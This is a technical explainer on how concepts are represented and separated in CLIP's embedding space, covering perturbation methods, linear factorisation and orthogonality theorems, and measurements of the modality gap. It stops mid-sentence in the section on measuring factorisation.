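# Perturbation analysis of CLIP's latent space: how concepts are represented and separated

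## What CLIP's latent space is and how it can be perturbed

Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training (CLIP) is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and a matching caption receive similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021. The space of all possible embeddings is CLIP's latent space, which image search, image classification and many text-to-image generators use.

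In perturbation analysis, researchers study this space by changing an image, a caption or an embedding in a controlled way, for instance by replacing "young" with "old", and recording which concepts change as a result. If glasses appear on the older face, CLIP may associate age with glasses, but the method that produced the "old" direction may instead have mixed the two, or the image generator may have added the glasses. Researchers cannot tell which of these happened from a single edited picture.

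### Training and the similarity score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text combinations, of which N are correct. Contrastive training raises the similarity of the N correct combinations and lowers that of the N² − N incorrect ones.

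Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption. It learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur, and switching from predicting words to matching images with texts made learning another four times more efficient. But matching only requires the model to establish which text as a whole belongs to which image. The objective does not require each concept to have its own direction, so any separation between concepts is a by-product of training.

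The similarity score for an image embedding x and a text embedding y is

similarity(x, y) = exp(t) · (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. exp(t) is a scale learned in training and capped at 100. In the usual vision-transformer versions of CLIP, embeddings have 512 numbers (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) or 768 (ViT-L/14). Because the score ignores the length of a vector, *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats embeddings as points on a sphere. Images and captions occupy separate regions of this sphere, a separation known as the modality gap.

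CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption scores highest against the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples. The word "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and adding "a type of pet" to the caption helps to settle it. Simple arithmetic on embeddings also helps. Averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded captions per class raised ImageNet accuracy by a further 3.5 points, presumably because the average keeps the class name and blurs the rest.

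### Pooled and token embeddings

The text encoder splits a caption into tokens (whole words or pieces of words), adds a marker at each end, and computes a vector for each token and marker. Each vector depends only on its own position and the ones before it, so only the vector at the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker can draw on the whole caption. CLIP normalises this vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to map it into the space that captions share with images. CLIP then uses the result, called the pooled embedding, to compute the similarity score.

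The token embeddings are the whole sequence of vectors, one per position, without that last multiplication. They have no image counterpart, and training shapes them only through their influence on the EOS vector. A concept direction found among pooled embeddings does not carry over unchanged to token embeddings, because the two kinds of vector have different coordinates even when they have the same number of entries.

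### How a text embedding steers an image generator

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. In training, random noise is added to an image and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran this process on a compressed version of the image, the design behind Stable Diffusion, and brought in the text through cross-attention. Each location in the unfinished picture yields a query vector (Q), and each token embedding yields a key (K) and a value (V). The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values: Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where d is the number of dimensions in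 a key. The keys determine where in the picture a word takes effect, and the values determine what it looks like there, as *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) explains. A location whose query matches two words receives a mixture of both values, so the colour meant for one object can reach another inside the generator, even if the token embeddings of the two objects are quite distinct.

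Generators that use the pooled embedding combine it with the number of the current denoising step into one vector, which rescales and shifts activations throughout the model. The pooled embedding has no spatial position, so it can affect features anywhere in the image.

Image generators differ in which embeddings they take as input. The entries below for the older Stable Diffusion versions and SDXL come from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), and those for the later models come from *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). OpenCLIP is a family of openly trained CLIP models. T5 and Qwen3 are language models trained on text, without CLIP's matching of images and captions.

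| Generator | Token embeddings from | Pooled embedding from |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | none |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0/2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | none |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL, CLIP ViT-L and CLIP ViT-bigG | CLIP ViT-L and CLIP ViT-bigG |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL | CLIP ViT-L |
| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3 | none from CLIP |

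In SDXL, the two text encoders produce vectors of 768 and 1,280 numbers for each of 77 positions, which the model joins into vectors of 2,048 numbers. Experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 test CLIP's token embeddings. In FLUX.1, CLIP supplies only the pooled embedding, so editing the token embeddings tests T5.

A generator can receive an embedding without relying on it. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) set the pooled CLIP embedding to zero in FLUX schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. For 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens, the average score on ImageReward, an automatic image-quality metric, fell from 6.2 to 4.5. For 1,000 long prompts of 77 tokens, it barely changed (10.3 against 10.4), whereas removing the T5 embeddings cut it to 2.4. In another generator, HiDream-Fast, removing the pooled embedding had no effect at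 either length. Yet the pooled embedding can still serve as a control. Adding a multiple of the difference between the conditioning vectors for "long hair" and "short hair" during generation changed the length of the hair in the picture. So a weak response to an ordinary prompt may reflect how little the generator uses the pooled embedding, and is poor evidence that CLIP fails to represent the concept.

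Spingarn and colleagues went further and removed context from all the text embeddings. They replaced each token's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, so the vector for "red" in "a red cube" no longer contained any information about the cube. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still generated pictures that a vision-language model rated on par with the originals, even for prompts with several objects and colours. The generators evidently infer which adjective belongs to which noun with the help of word order. In a perturbation study, a colour on the wrong object may therefore be the generator's error. However, all three models are transformers, and the result may not hold for older Stable Diffusion versions, which have a different architecture and rely on CLIP alone.

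### Directions, separability and entanglement

A concept direction is a vector whose addition to an embedding is meant to strengthen one concept. The standard illustration comes from an older kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector into a picture. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for a flat boundary in the space of those vectors, with young faces on one side and old faces on the other. The vector n_old, of length one and at right angles to the boundary, is then the "old" direction, and the edit is

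x′ = x + α · n_old

where α sets the strength. On clear-cut examples the boundary for age was right 97.9% of the time and the one for eyeglasses 95.6%. On 480,000 random samples the figures were 75.3% and 80.1%, so a single direction captures a concept only approximately.

Old people wear glasses more often than young people, so the directions n_old and n_glasses may overlap. Suppose n_old · n_glasses = 0.3. A step of α = 2 along n_old then also moves the embedding by 0.6 along n_glasses, and glasses may appear on a face that the researcher only wanted to age. Here n_old is a shared direction, and the glasses are an off-target effect. If the dot product were 0, the directions would be orthogonal, and the step would not change the embedding's position along n_glasses.

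Shen and colleagues remove the overlap by replacing n_old with n_old − (n_old · n_glasses) · n_glasses. In the example, the new direction has no component along n_glasses and still moves the embedding along n_old at 0.91 times the former rate. To protect several concepts at once, the researcher subtracts the part of n_old that lies in the subspace made up of all combinations of their directions. Concepts with many values, such as colour, may also need a subspace, because red, green and blue do not lie on a single line.

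Separability is the degree to which a researcher can change or read out one concept in a representation without affecting another, and entanglement is the lack of separability. Age and glasses, for example, could be separable in CLIP's token embeddings but entangled in its pooled embedding, or separable in both but entangled in the picture.

The cosine between two directions is a common measure of entanglement, but Shen and colleagues derive it for vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which spreads equally in all directions. In general, the covariance of two concept scores is n_oldᵀ Σ n_glasses, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. This equals the plain product only if Σ is the identity matrix. CLIP's embeddings do not meet that condition. Yu and colleagues describe their spread as strongly uneven and rescale the space before modeling it. Two orthogonal directions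 in CLIP can therefore still carry correlated concepts.

The direction itself can also cause unwanted changes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) builds directions in the text encoders of image generators by subtracting the average embedding of one set of prompts from that of a contrasting set. When the prompts paired "a young woman" with "an old man", the resulting age direction also changed gender. When they paired "a young person" with "an old person", and the average included only the vectors for the words "young" and "old", the edit changed gender much less. The encoder was the same in both cases, so most of that entanglement came from the prompts.

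Such repair does not always work. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tries to correct searches in which CLIP attached an attribute to the wrong object. Adding an attribute vector to the text embedding corrected many of these errors but failed for shape, which accounted for 94 of the 408 wrong pairings. The paper attributes this failure to CLIP's text space tying shape to the identity of the noun. That is plausible, since a ball is round by definition, but a vector built differently might work better.

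### Where to perturb and how to read the effect

A perturbation can be applied to the input, the final embedding or the activations in between, which are the outputs of the encoder's intermediate layers. Editing the input's pixels or words keeps the test realistic, but an edit to a photograph rarely changes exactly one thing. Adding or removing a vector in the final embedding gives exact control over the change, but may produce an embedding that no real image or caption would have. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports experiments on intermediate activations that boosted or suppressed individual features in a CLIP image encoder. At high strengths, and with many features changed at once, the results drifted in unintended directions. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in GANs, where faces far from the boundary no longer resembled the original person. An off-target effect at one large step size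 is therefore weak evidence of entanglement, and it is better to test a range of strengths.

There are also several ways to read the effect:

- **Similarity scores.** The researcher compares the perturbed embedding with a set of captions, some for the target concept and some for concepts that should stay put. This needs no further model, but CLIP is then judge of its own embeddings. For the off-target captions, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses two measures: how far the probability distribution over them shifts, and how much their ranking changes.
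- **A trained classifier.** A linear classifier, or probe, learns to detect a concept from embeddings, and the researcher checks whether its verdict changes. A probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses. For this reason *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of language models that accept images, adds the candidate direction to the model's activations and checks whether the captions it produces change too.
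- **A decoded picture.** An image generator draws the perturbed embedding, and people or an automatic judge compare the result with the original. The effect is visible to anyone, but the generator's own habits become part of the measurement.
- **A description in words.** In the *Sparse CLIP* experiments, a language model connected to the image encoder answered the question "What's in the picture?" before and after the change. Here the language model may fill in details that the embedding does not contain.

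A finding is much stronger when two readouts with different weaknesses agree on it. If a classifier on the embedding detects no change in glasses but the decoded picture shows them, the generator is the most likely source.

A concept perturbation should change something that a person can name and leave the rest alone, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, made to cause errors. The two can still use similar techniques. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes a search for pixel changes that would push an image along the main axes of variation in CLIP's space. Changes below 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 moved the embedding a long way, while the picture looked almost the same. A large shift in an embedding therefore does not prove that a concept in the image has changed, and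 a perturbation found by optimising through CLIP needs to be checked by some means other than CLIP's own score.

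## Theory: when concepts get separate directions

Two theorems give conditions under which concepts get separate directions in CLIP, although its training does not require this. One relates the geometry of text embeddings to the probabilities that CLIP assigns to captions. The other concerns image embeddings and starts from the practical requirement that a classifier trained on some combinations of concepts should also work on combinations missing from its training data.

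### Linear factorisation and ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, consider a grid of captions, for example every pairing of a colour with an object. The embeddings of the grid have a linear factorisation if there is one vector for each colour and one for each object such that every caption's embedding is the sum of its two vectors. For k concepts with values z₁ to z_k, the condition is

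u(z₁, …, z_k) = u(z₁) + … + u(z_k)

Caption embeddings factor into a sum of one vector per concept exactly when the difference between any two embeddings depends only on the concepts in which the captions differ. For example, "red car" minus "blue car" must equal "red house" minus "blue house", so the four embeddings form the corners of a parallelogram. Ten colours and twenty objects make 200 captions, whose embeddings could span 200 dimensions, but if they factor, they span at most 1 + 9 + 19 = 29.

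The vectors in the sum are not unique, because adding some vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the objects leaves every total unchanged. Trager and colleagues make them unique by subtracting the overall mean, u₀, and requiring the colour vectors and the object vectors each to sum to zero. They call the resulting vectors ideal words. An ideal word has meaning only relative to the alternatives in the grid. In a grid of red and blue, the vector for "red" points towards red and away from blue, and adding green to the grid would change it.

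Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers, and that the four captions were at these points:

red car (3, 1), blue car (1, 1), red house (3, −1), blue house (1, −1)

The mean u₀ is (2, 0). The two red captions average (3, 0), and subtracting the mean gives (1, 0) as the ideal word for red. In the same way, blue is (−1, 0), car is (0, 1) and house is (0, −1). The sum u₀ + red + car is (3, 1), which is exactly the embedding of "red car", and the corresponding sums for the other three captions also equal their embeddings.

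Real embeddings do not factor exactly, but the same averaging still works. Trager and colleagues prove that it produces the factored set nearest to the real one, in the sense of the smallest total squared distance. To see what happens to an exception, move "red house" by the vector e = (0, 0.8), as if the phrase had a special meaning of its own:

| Caption | Embedding | Nearest factored approximation | Residual |
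|---|---|---|---|
| red car | (3, 1) | (3, 1.2) | (0, −0.2) |
| blue car | (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0.2) |
| red house | (3, −0.2) | (3, −0.4) | (0, 0.2) |
| blue house | (1, −1) | (1, −0.8) | (0, −0.2) |

In a 2×2 grid, the residual of each cell is, up to its sign, one quarter of red car − blue car − red house + blue house (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024, *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*). Every residual is therefore a quarter as long as e, so a 2×2 test can show that something does not factor, but not which caption is the odd one.

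The exception also changes the colour direction. The step from blue to red is (2, 0) among cars and (2, 0.8) among houses, so the average is (2, 0.4). Adding this average step to "blue car" gives (3, 1.4) instead of (3, 1), an off-target effect along the axis that separates cars from houses, although neither car caption has moved. With b objects, one odd caption shifts the colour step by e/b, so using four objects instead of two would halve the error.

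"Green house" is a real case of this kind, because a greenhouse need not be green. Trager and colleagues computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced pictures of green-coloured houses when given the sum for "green" and "house". The appendix of *Linear Spaces of Meanings* describes using the same text encoder but putting all the weight in the average for "green" on "house". Amplifying that vector made the pictures look more like greenhouses. The appendix also reports larger residuals for grids that contain idioms such as "big apple" and "cold shoulder".

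CLIP normalises its embeddings to the surface of a sphere, but plain averaging ignores this and can produce vectors off that surface. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes a later version for image embeddings, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings, which measures distance along the sphere's surface. It replaces the ordinary mean with the point that has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the embeddings.

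### The conditional-independence theorem

Trager and colleagues then connect factorisation to CLIP's probabilities. CLIP turns the scores of a set of captions against an image into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. The theorem assumes that the image embeddings span the whole space, meaning that they do not all lie in a subspace of lower dimension. The embeddings of a grid of captions then factor linearly if and only if the concepts are conditionally independent given any image:

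p(colour, object | image) = p(colour | image) · p(object | image)

If a caption's embedding is a sum with one term per concept, so is its score against an image, and the exponential turns that score into a product with one factor per concept. For the converse, taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so the nearest factored approximation has the same score against every image as the real embedding. Because the image embeddings span the space, the approximation and the real embedding must be identical.

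In the example, an image with the embedding (1, 2) scores 5 with "red car", 3 with "blue car", 1 with "red house" and −1 with "blue house". For both objects, the red caption scores two points higher than the blue one, so the odds of red are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. Moving "red house" by e raises its score to 2.6. The odds of red are then about 37 to 1 for houses and still 7.4 to 1 for cars, so they now depend on the object in the caption.

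Concepts can be correlated in the data and still be conditionally independent given each image. Suppose that 100 portraits consist of 40 of old people with glasses, 10 of old people without, 10 of young people with glasses and 40 of young people without. Age and glasses are strongly correlated. But if every portrait is sharp, the image alone shows whether the person is old and whether they wear glasses, so being told that the person is old adds nothing about the glasses. The embeddings of the two concepts can therefore factor despite the correlation.

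Correlation between concepts matters when an image is ambiguous. If a portrait is too blurred to show either age or glasses, a model trained on these 100 pictures would do best to predict glasses with 80% probability if the person is old and 20% if the person is young. Age and glasses are then not conditionally independent given that image, so the theorem rules out an exact factorisation. Factorisation can also fail when concepts are uncorrelated. A dataset could contain equal numbers of green cars, white cars, green houses and white houses, and "green house" could still match pictures of glasshouses in a way that neither word explains alone.

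Requiring concepts to be independent given any image is strict, so Trager and colleagues also examine weaker conditions. If an image's most likely value for each concept does not depend on the other concepts, the factored approximation picks the same caption for that image as the original embeddings do. If the full ranking of values does not depend on the other concepts, and this holds for images that cover the entire sphere, the embeddings must factor exactly. CLIP's image embeddings occupy only one region of the sphere, so the second result does not show exact factoring for CLIP, but the first explains why factored approximations can classify well.

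The theorem relates two descriptions of the same model, but it leaves open whether CLIP satisfies either. In the 2024 paper, Trager and colleagues tested the correspondence on a small transformer that predicted one variable from two others, each with ten possible values. When the two inputs were conditionally independent given the output, the input embeddings came to factor during training, even if the concepts did not line up with the input tokens. When the data lacked this independence, training destroyed a rough factorisation that was there at the start. An untrained transformer already encodes "red car" and "blue car" in a partly additive way because each concept has its own word, so tests on captions can find some factorisation that training did not produce.

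A photograph of a red car beside a blue house does not fit the theorem's setting, because it has no single colour. Exact factorisation causes a problem here, because the scores for "red car" and "blue house" always add up to the same total as the scores for "blue car" and "red house" (in the original example, each pair of embeddings sums to (4, 0)). No image embedding can therefore score both true captions above both false ones. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that CLIP's embedding of a scene with several objects is close to a sum of one part per object, and that each part splits further into concepts. If the second split were exact, the sum would not encode which colour belonged to which object.

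### What factorisation predicts for a perturbation

If the text embeddings factor, replacing "red" with "blue" in a caption shifts its embedding by the same vector whatever the noun, so adding that vector to the embedding of "a red car" gives exactly the embedding of "a blue car". Researchers can check this without an image generator. A shift that varies with the noun is direct evidence that the embeddings of those captions do not factor.

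Some pairs of concepts are independent only given a third. For example, age and beard might be independent among men and among women, but not across both groups combined. The 2024 paper shows that in such cases the embeddings factor within each group. The steps can differ between groups, so an "old" vector averaged over men and women may not fit either group.

The theorem covers only the embeddings that enter the similarity score, not the token embeddings that Stable Diffusion reads. Trager and colleagues used the token embeddings to make their pictures of green houses. The pictures are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee that the same method will work for other concepts.

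It also leaves the angles between directions open. As the appendix of *Linear Spaces of Meanings* points out, an invertible linear map can change all the text embeddings, and a compensating map can change all the image embeddings, without altering a single probability. Suppose that such a map slants the original grid:

red car (3.5, 1), blue car (1.5, 1), red house (2.5, −1), blue house (0.5, −1)

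These points still factor exactly. The step from blue to red is still (2, 0), but the step from house to car is now (1, 2), so the cosine between the two steps is 0.45 instead of 0.

The slant does not affect ordinary classification, but it does affect the common technique of adding a text-derived vector to an image embedding. In the slanted grid, adding the colour step (2, 0) to an image raises the score of "car" relative to "house" by (2, 0) · (1, 2) = 2, while in the upright grid the relative score does not change. Two models with identical probabilities can therefore respond differently to the same edit. A colour step taken from image embeddings would avoid the problem if each concept in a caption affected only the matching concept in the image. The 2024 paper proves that, under this condition, the text vector for one concept is orthogonal to the image vectors of all the others.

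### The orthogonality theorem

A different argument does fix the angles. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from image embeddings and ask what geometry they need if linear classifiers are to generalise to unseen combinations. The image encoder stays fixed. For each concept, gradient descent trains a linear classifier on images that show only some of the combinations. The theorem imposes three requirements, which the paper calls desiderata:

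- Divisibility: every combination must have a region of the space in which the classifiers would output it.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset must classify all the combinations correctly, including the missing ones.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets must assign the same probabilities to every image.

Two rules define the permitted subsets. One allows any subset of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other allows subsets of 1 + k combinations, made up of one anchor and k variants that each differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts of two values each, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

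If the three requirements hold, each concept has two values, and the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, then the image embeddings must factor linearly. In addition, the step between the two values of one concept must be orthogonal to the step of every other concept. The proof goes as follows:

1. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the boundary with the widest margin, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.
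2. In the anchor-and-variants design, only one example has the flipped value of a given concept. Being alone in its class, it must lie exactly on the margin. Each combination plays this part in some permitted subset, and stability makes the classifier the same for all of them. Every combination therefore lies exactly on the margin of every classifier, and its score for a concept depends on nothing but that concept.
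3. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. Comparing neighbouring subsets shows that this line must join two images that differ only in the concept in question.
4. Flipping a concept therefore moves the embedding by the same vector everywhere, which is linear factorisation.
5. Flipping another concept leaves the first concept's score unchanged, so the two steps must be at right angles.

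The slanted grid shows why the last condition is needed. If we train a colour classifier on all the points except "blue car", the shortest line between the classes joins "blue house" (0.5, −1) and "red house" (2.5, −1), so the boundary is the vertical line x = 1.5. "Blue car" lies exactly on this boundary, and with any greater slant the classifier would label it red. If we leave out "blue house" instead, the boundary is 2x − y = 4, which classifies all four points correctly. Stability fails because the classifier depends on which combination was left out. In the upright grid, all four training sets give the boundary x = 2.

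Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse: in the same setting, factorisation with orthogonal steps is sufficient for classifiers to generalise in this way.

The paper also shows that an embedding needs at least k dimensions if linear classifiers are to read k concepts in every combination. Each concept with two values adds one flat boundary, and the k boundaries must divide the space into at least 2^k regions, one for each combination. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for the eight combinations of three concepts. The bound does not grow with the number of values per concept, because any number of values can lie along one axis. It also does not depend on stability or gradient descent.

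With 512 or 768 dimensions, CLIP has room for several hundred concepts by this measure. Far fewer fit if every matching caption must receive one fixed score and every wrong caption another. In that case, k concepts with n values each need 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, so twenty concepts with forty values each would need 781, more than the 768 of ViT-L/14.

### How much weight the assumptions carry

The proof covers only concepts with two values. For concepts with more, Uselis and colleagues test real models against what they call the natural extension, in which every difference between values of one concept is orthogonal to every difference between values of another. They do not prove that this condition is necessary. They do prove a weaker result for the general case. If the embeddings factor, a researcher can recover the vectors from a suitable small set of combinations and build classifiers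 from them.

Assuming linear classifiers fits CLIP well, since zero-shot classification uses the text embeddings of the class captions as the weights of a linear classifier. The assumption does not fit image generators, which pass an embedding through many non-linear layers. A generator could mix two concepts that have orthogonal directions, or distinguish two that no linear classifier can separate.

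The right angles come from gradient descent. In the slanted grid, the linear boundary 2x − y = 4 classifies all four combinations correctly, but gradient descent misses it for some training sets. CLIP's zero-shot classifiers come from the text encoder, which does not learn them on frozen image embeddings. The two theorems therefore do not contradict each other, because CLIP could combine slanted directions with text embeddings that compensate for the slant.

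Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed encoder is a simplification. Their theorem assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, on many different subsets, whereas CLIP's encoders learn once from a single dataset.

Stability is the theorem's most demanding assumption, and the conclusion does not hold without it. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear classifiers sort perfectly but that do not factor into a sum of one vector per concept. In some of these, such a sum accounts for only 32% of the variation. Good accuracy on unseen combinations therefore does not prove that concepts have separate directions. They also find that pretrained models show the predicted geometry only in part, and exact stability is unrealistic for real training, so the theorem is best read as describing an ideal case.

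The theory predicts that, in a model meeting all the conditions, adding the step for one concept to any image embedding would flip that concept's classifier and leave the scores of all the others unchanged. The step would also be perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so the two usual ways of finding a concept direction, subtracting averages and training a classifier, would agree. In the slanted grid, subtracting averages gives (2, 0) and the correct classifier gives (2, −1), a difference of 27 degrees. The averaged step changes only colour, while a step along (2, −1) also moves the embedding from car towards house. Disagreement between the two methods is therefore an easily computed warning that an edit may have off-target effects.

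### Two readings of "shared direction"

The phrase "related concepts share a direction" can refer to two values of one concept or to two different concepts, and only the second is entanglement.

Red and blue are mutually exclusive values of one concept, so an edit that makes a car bluer should make it less red. In a grid with only two colours, their ideal words are exact opposites because they sum to zero. An ordered concept such as size could have small, medium and large at −1, 0 and 1 on one line, and Uselis and colleagues show that linear classifiers can still tell such values apart. The only practical consequence of sharing a line is that the strength of the edit selects the value, so from small, a step of 1 leads to medium and a step of 2 to large. Uselis and colleagues' theorem puts no condition on the angles between values of the same concept, so a large positive or negative cosine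 between "small" and "large" is no sign of entanglement.

Different concepts, such as age and glasses, are hardest to separate when they lie along a single line. Suppose that ageing moves an embedding by 2 and glasses move it by 1 along the same line. Young people without glasses are then at 0, young people with glasses at 1, old people without glasses at 2 and old people with glasses at 3. A threshold at 1.5 separates young from old, but no threshold separates people with glasses from those without. Doubling the glasses edit on a young face without glasses moves it to 2, the position of an old person without glasses. Choosing a different vector can't fix this, because the embedding has only one dimension for two concepts.

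If the two directions only overlap, the embedding still holds enough information to separate the concepts. To find out which case applies, a researcher can train a linear classifier for each concept. If both classifiers are correct on all four combinations of glasses and age, their boundaries cannot be parallel, so some vector raises the score for glasses without changing the score for age. If an edit still changes age, that suggests the vector was poorly chosen or the image generator caused the change. Correcting the vector may weaken the edit.

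## Measurements of the embeddings as they stand

The two theorems describe what CLIP's embeddings would look like if concepts had separate directions. Several groups have tested how close real models come to this by embedding large sets of images and captions and measuring the distances and angles between the embeddings. An angle depends on the point it is measured from, so the embeddings' location in the space matters.

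### Two shells away from the origin

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined embeddings of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions, before CLIP scales them to length one. In ViT-B/32, the images form one thin shell and the captions another. Each shell is an ellipsoid because the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Image embeddings lie 7.59 from their mean on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the middle of the shell is empty. Neither shell is centred at the origin. The distance from the origin to the mean embedding is 0.94 times the shell's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for captions. ViT-L/14 has a similar geometry.

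Because of this offset, raw cosines between embeddings are too high. Take two images with embeddings m + a and m + b, where m is the mean. If the images have nothing in common, a and b are roughly at right angles to each other and to m, and the cosine is

cos ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + r²)

where r is the radius of the shell. The measured offsets give about 0.47 for two unrelated images and 0.51 for two unrelated captions. Two images that differ from the mean in exactly opposite ways would have a raw cosine close to 0, which looks like no relation at all. Once m has gone, the cosines are 0 for the unrelated pair and −1 for the opposites, as they should be.

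The same problem affects concept directions. The mean accounts for about half of the squared length of a typical caption embedding, so using the raw embedding of "glasses" as a direction largely adds what all captions share. Subtracting one caption embedding from another removes the shared part, and so does subtracting the overall mean, as in the calculation of ideal words.

Levi and Gilboa also offer a reason for the offset. They define the conformity of an embedding as its average cosine with the others in the set, and find that it correlates at 0.9998 with the embedding's cosine with the mean. Common scenes lie near the mean and unusual ones far from it. This helps in contrastive training because a batch often contains several captions that would fit a common scene, and a position near the mean reduces the loss from confusing them. But a common photograph can have an unusual caption, so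 the two may need different positions relative to the mean. Levi and Gilboa suggest that this is why images and captions have separate shells. They moved the image shell towards and away from the origin and compared the distributions of conformity among images and among captions, which matched best near the trained position. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since the match could be a by-product of training and not the reason for the gap.

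### The modality gap and what centring does

A linear classifier can tell every MS-COCO image from every caption using only two of the 512 numbers in a ViT-B/32 embedding. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. For each of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, they pooled the image and caption embeddings and found the direction in which the pooled set varies most. This direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the caption mean. The strongest "concept" in any such mixture is therefore whether an item is an image or a text, and a researcher looking for other concepts needs to remove it first.

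It is less clear whether one vector describes the gap for every pair. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the distance between an image and its caption hardly varies from pair to pair, and therefore treats the gap as constant. But pairs can be the same distance apart in different directions, and Sharma and Saxena still find structure in the embeddings after removing the main direction.

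The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts the image mean from every image embedding and the caption mean from every caption embedding. This changes the model's predictions as well as the angles between embeddings. If we subtract a fixed vector g from every image embedding, the score against a caption y falls by g · y. This amount is the same for every image but differs between captions, so the subtraction favours some classes over others. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted only the images' average component along the gap direction, 27% of zero-shot predictions changed. Of all images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%.

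Full centring of both modalities raised average accuracy by 2.5 points in the same experiments, but the effect varies by dataset. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), it ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on a flower dataset to a gain of 4.1 points on a satellite image dataset. The paper treats centring as a diagnostic tool, not as an improvement to the model. Researchers doing perturbation studies should therefore centre embeddings before comparing directions, but should not assume that a centred model behaves like the original.

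Centring also leaves the shells stretched. Whitening corrects this by rescaling the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. Levi and Gilboa found that the lengths of whitened embeddings still vary eight to nine times as much as a normal distribution would predict. Yu and colleagues model whitened embeddings as a mixture of many clusters on the sphere, each with a coherent meaning. If this model is right, a direction averaged over the whole space may fit some clusters better than others.

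### How much of an image embedding is a sum of concepts

Uselis and colleagues measured how far the image embeddings of pretrained models satisfy linear factorisation. They needed images in which every combination of concepts occurs, and ordinary photographs do not provide them. Their main datasets contain one image for each combination:

| Dataset | Pictures | Concepts, with number of values | Images |
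|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | rendered animals in rendered scenes | background 64, animal 68, size 3, texture 3 | 39,168 |
| dSprites | simple drawn shapes | colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | real objects in a controlled set-up | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 64,800 |

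Two of the three datasets are synthetic, and the third is far from everyday photographs. But no concept in them is correlated with any other, so the average over all images with a given size doesn't favor certain animals. Concept directions from web photographs or captions can mix correlated concepts.

The measurement has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier for each concept, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the classifiers' weights. This discards information unrelated to the listed concepts.
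2. Whiten what remains.
3. Subtract the overall mean, and average the embeddings of all images that share a value, such as "small". This gives one vector u for each value, the image counterpart of an ideal word.
4. Compare each embedding with the sum of the vectors for its values.

The score is

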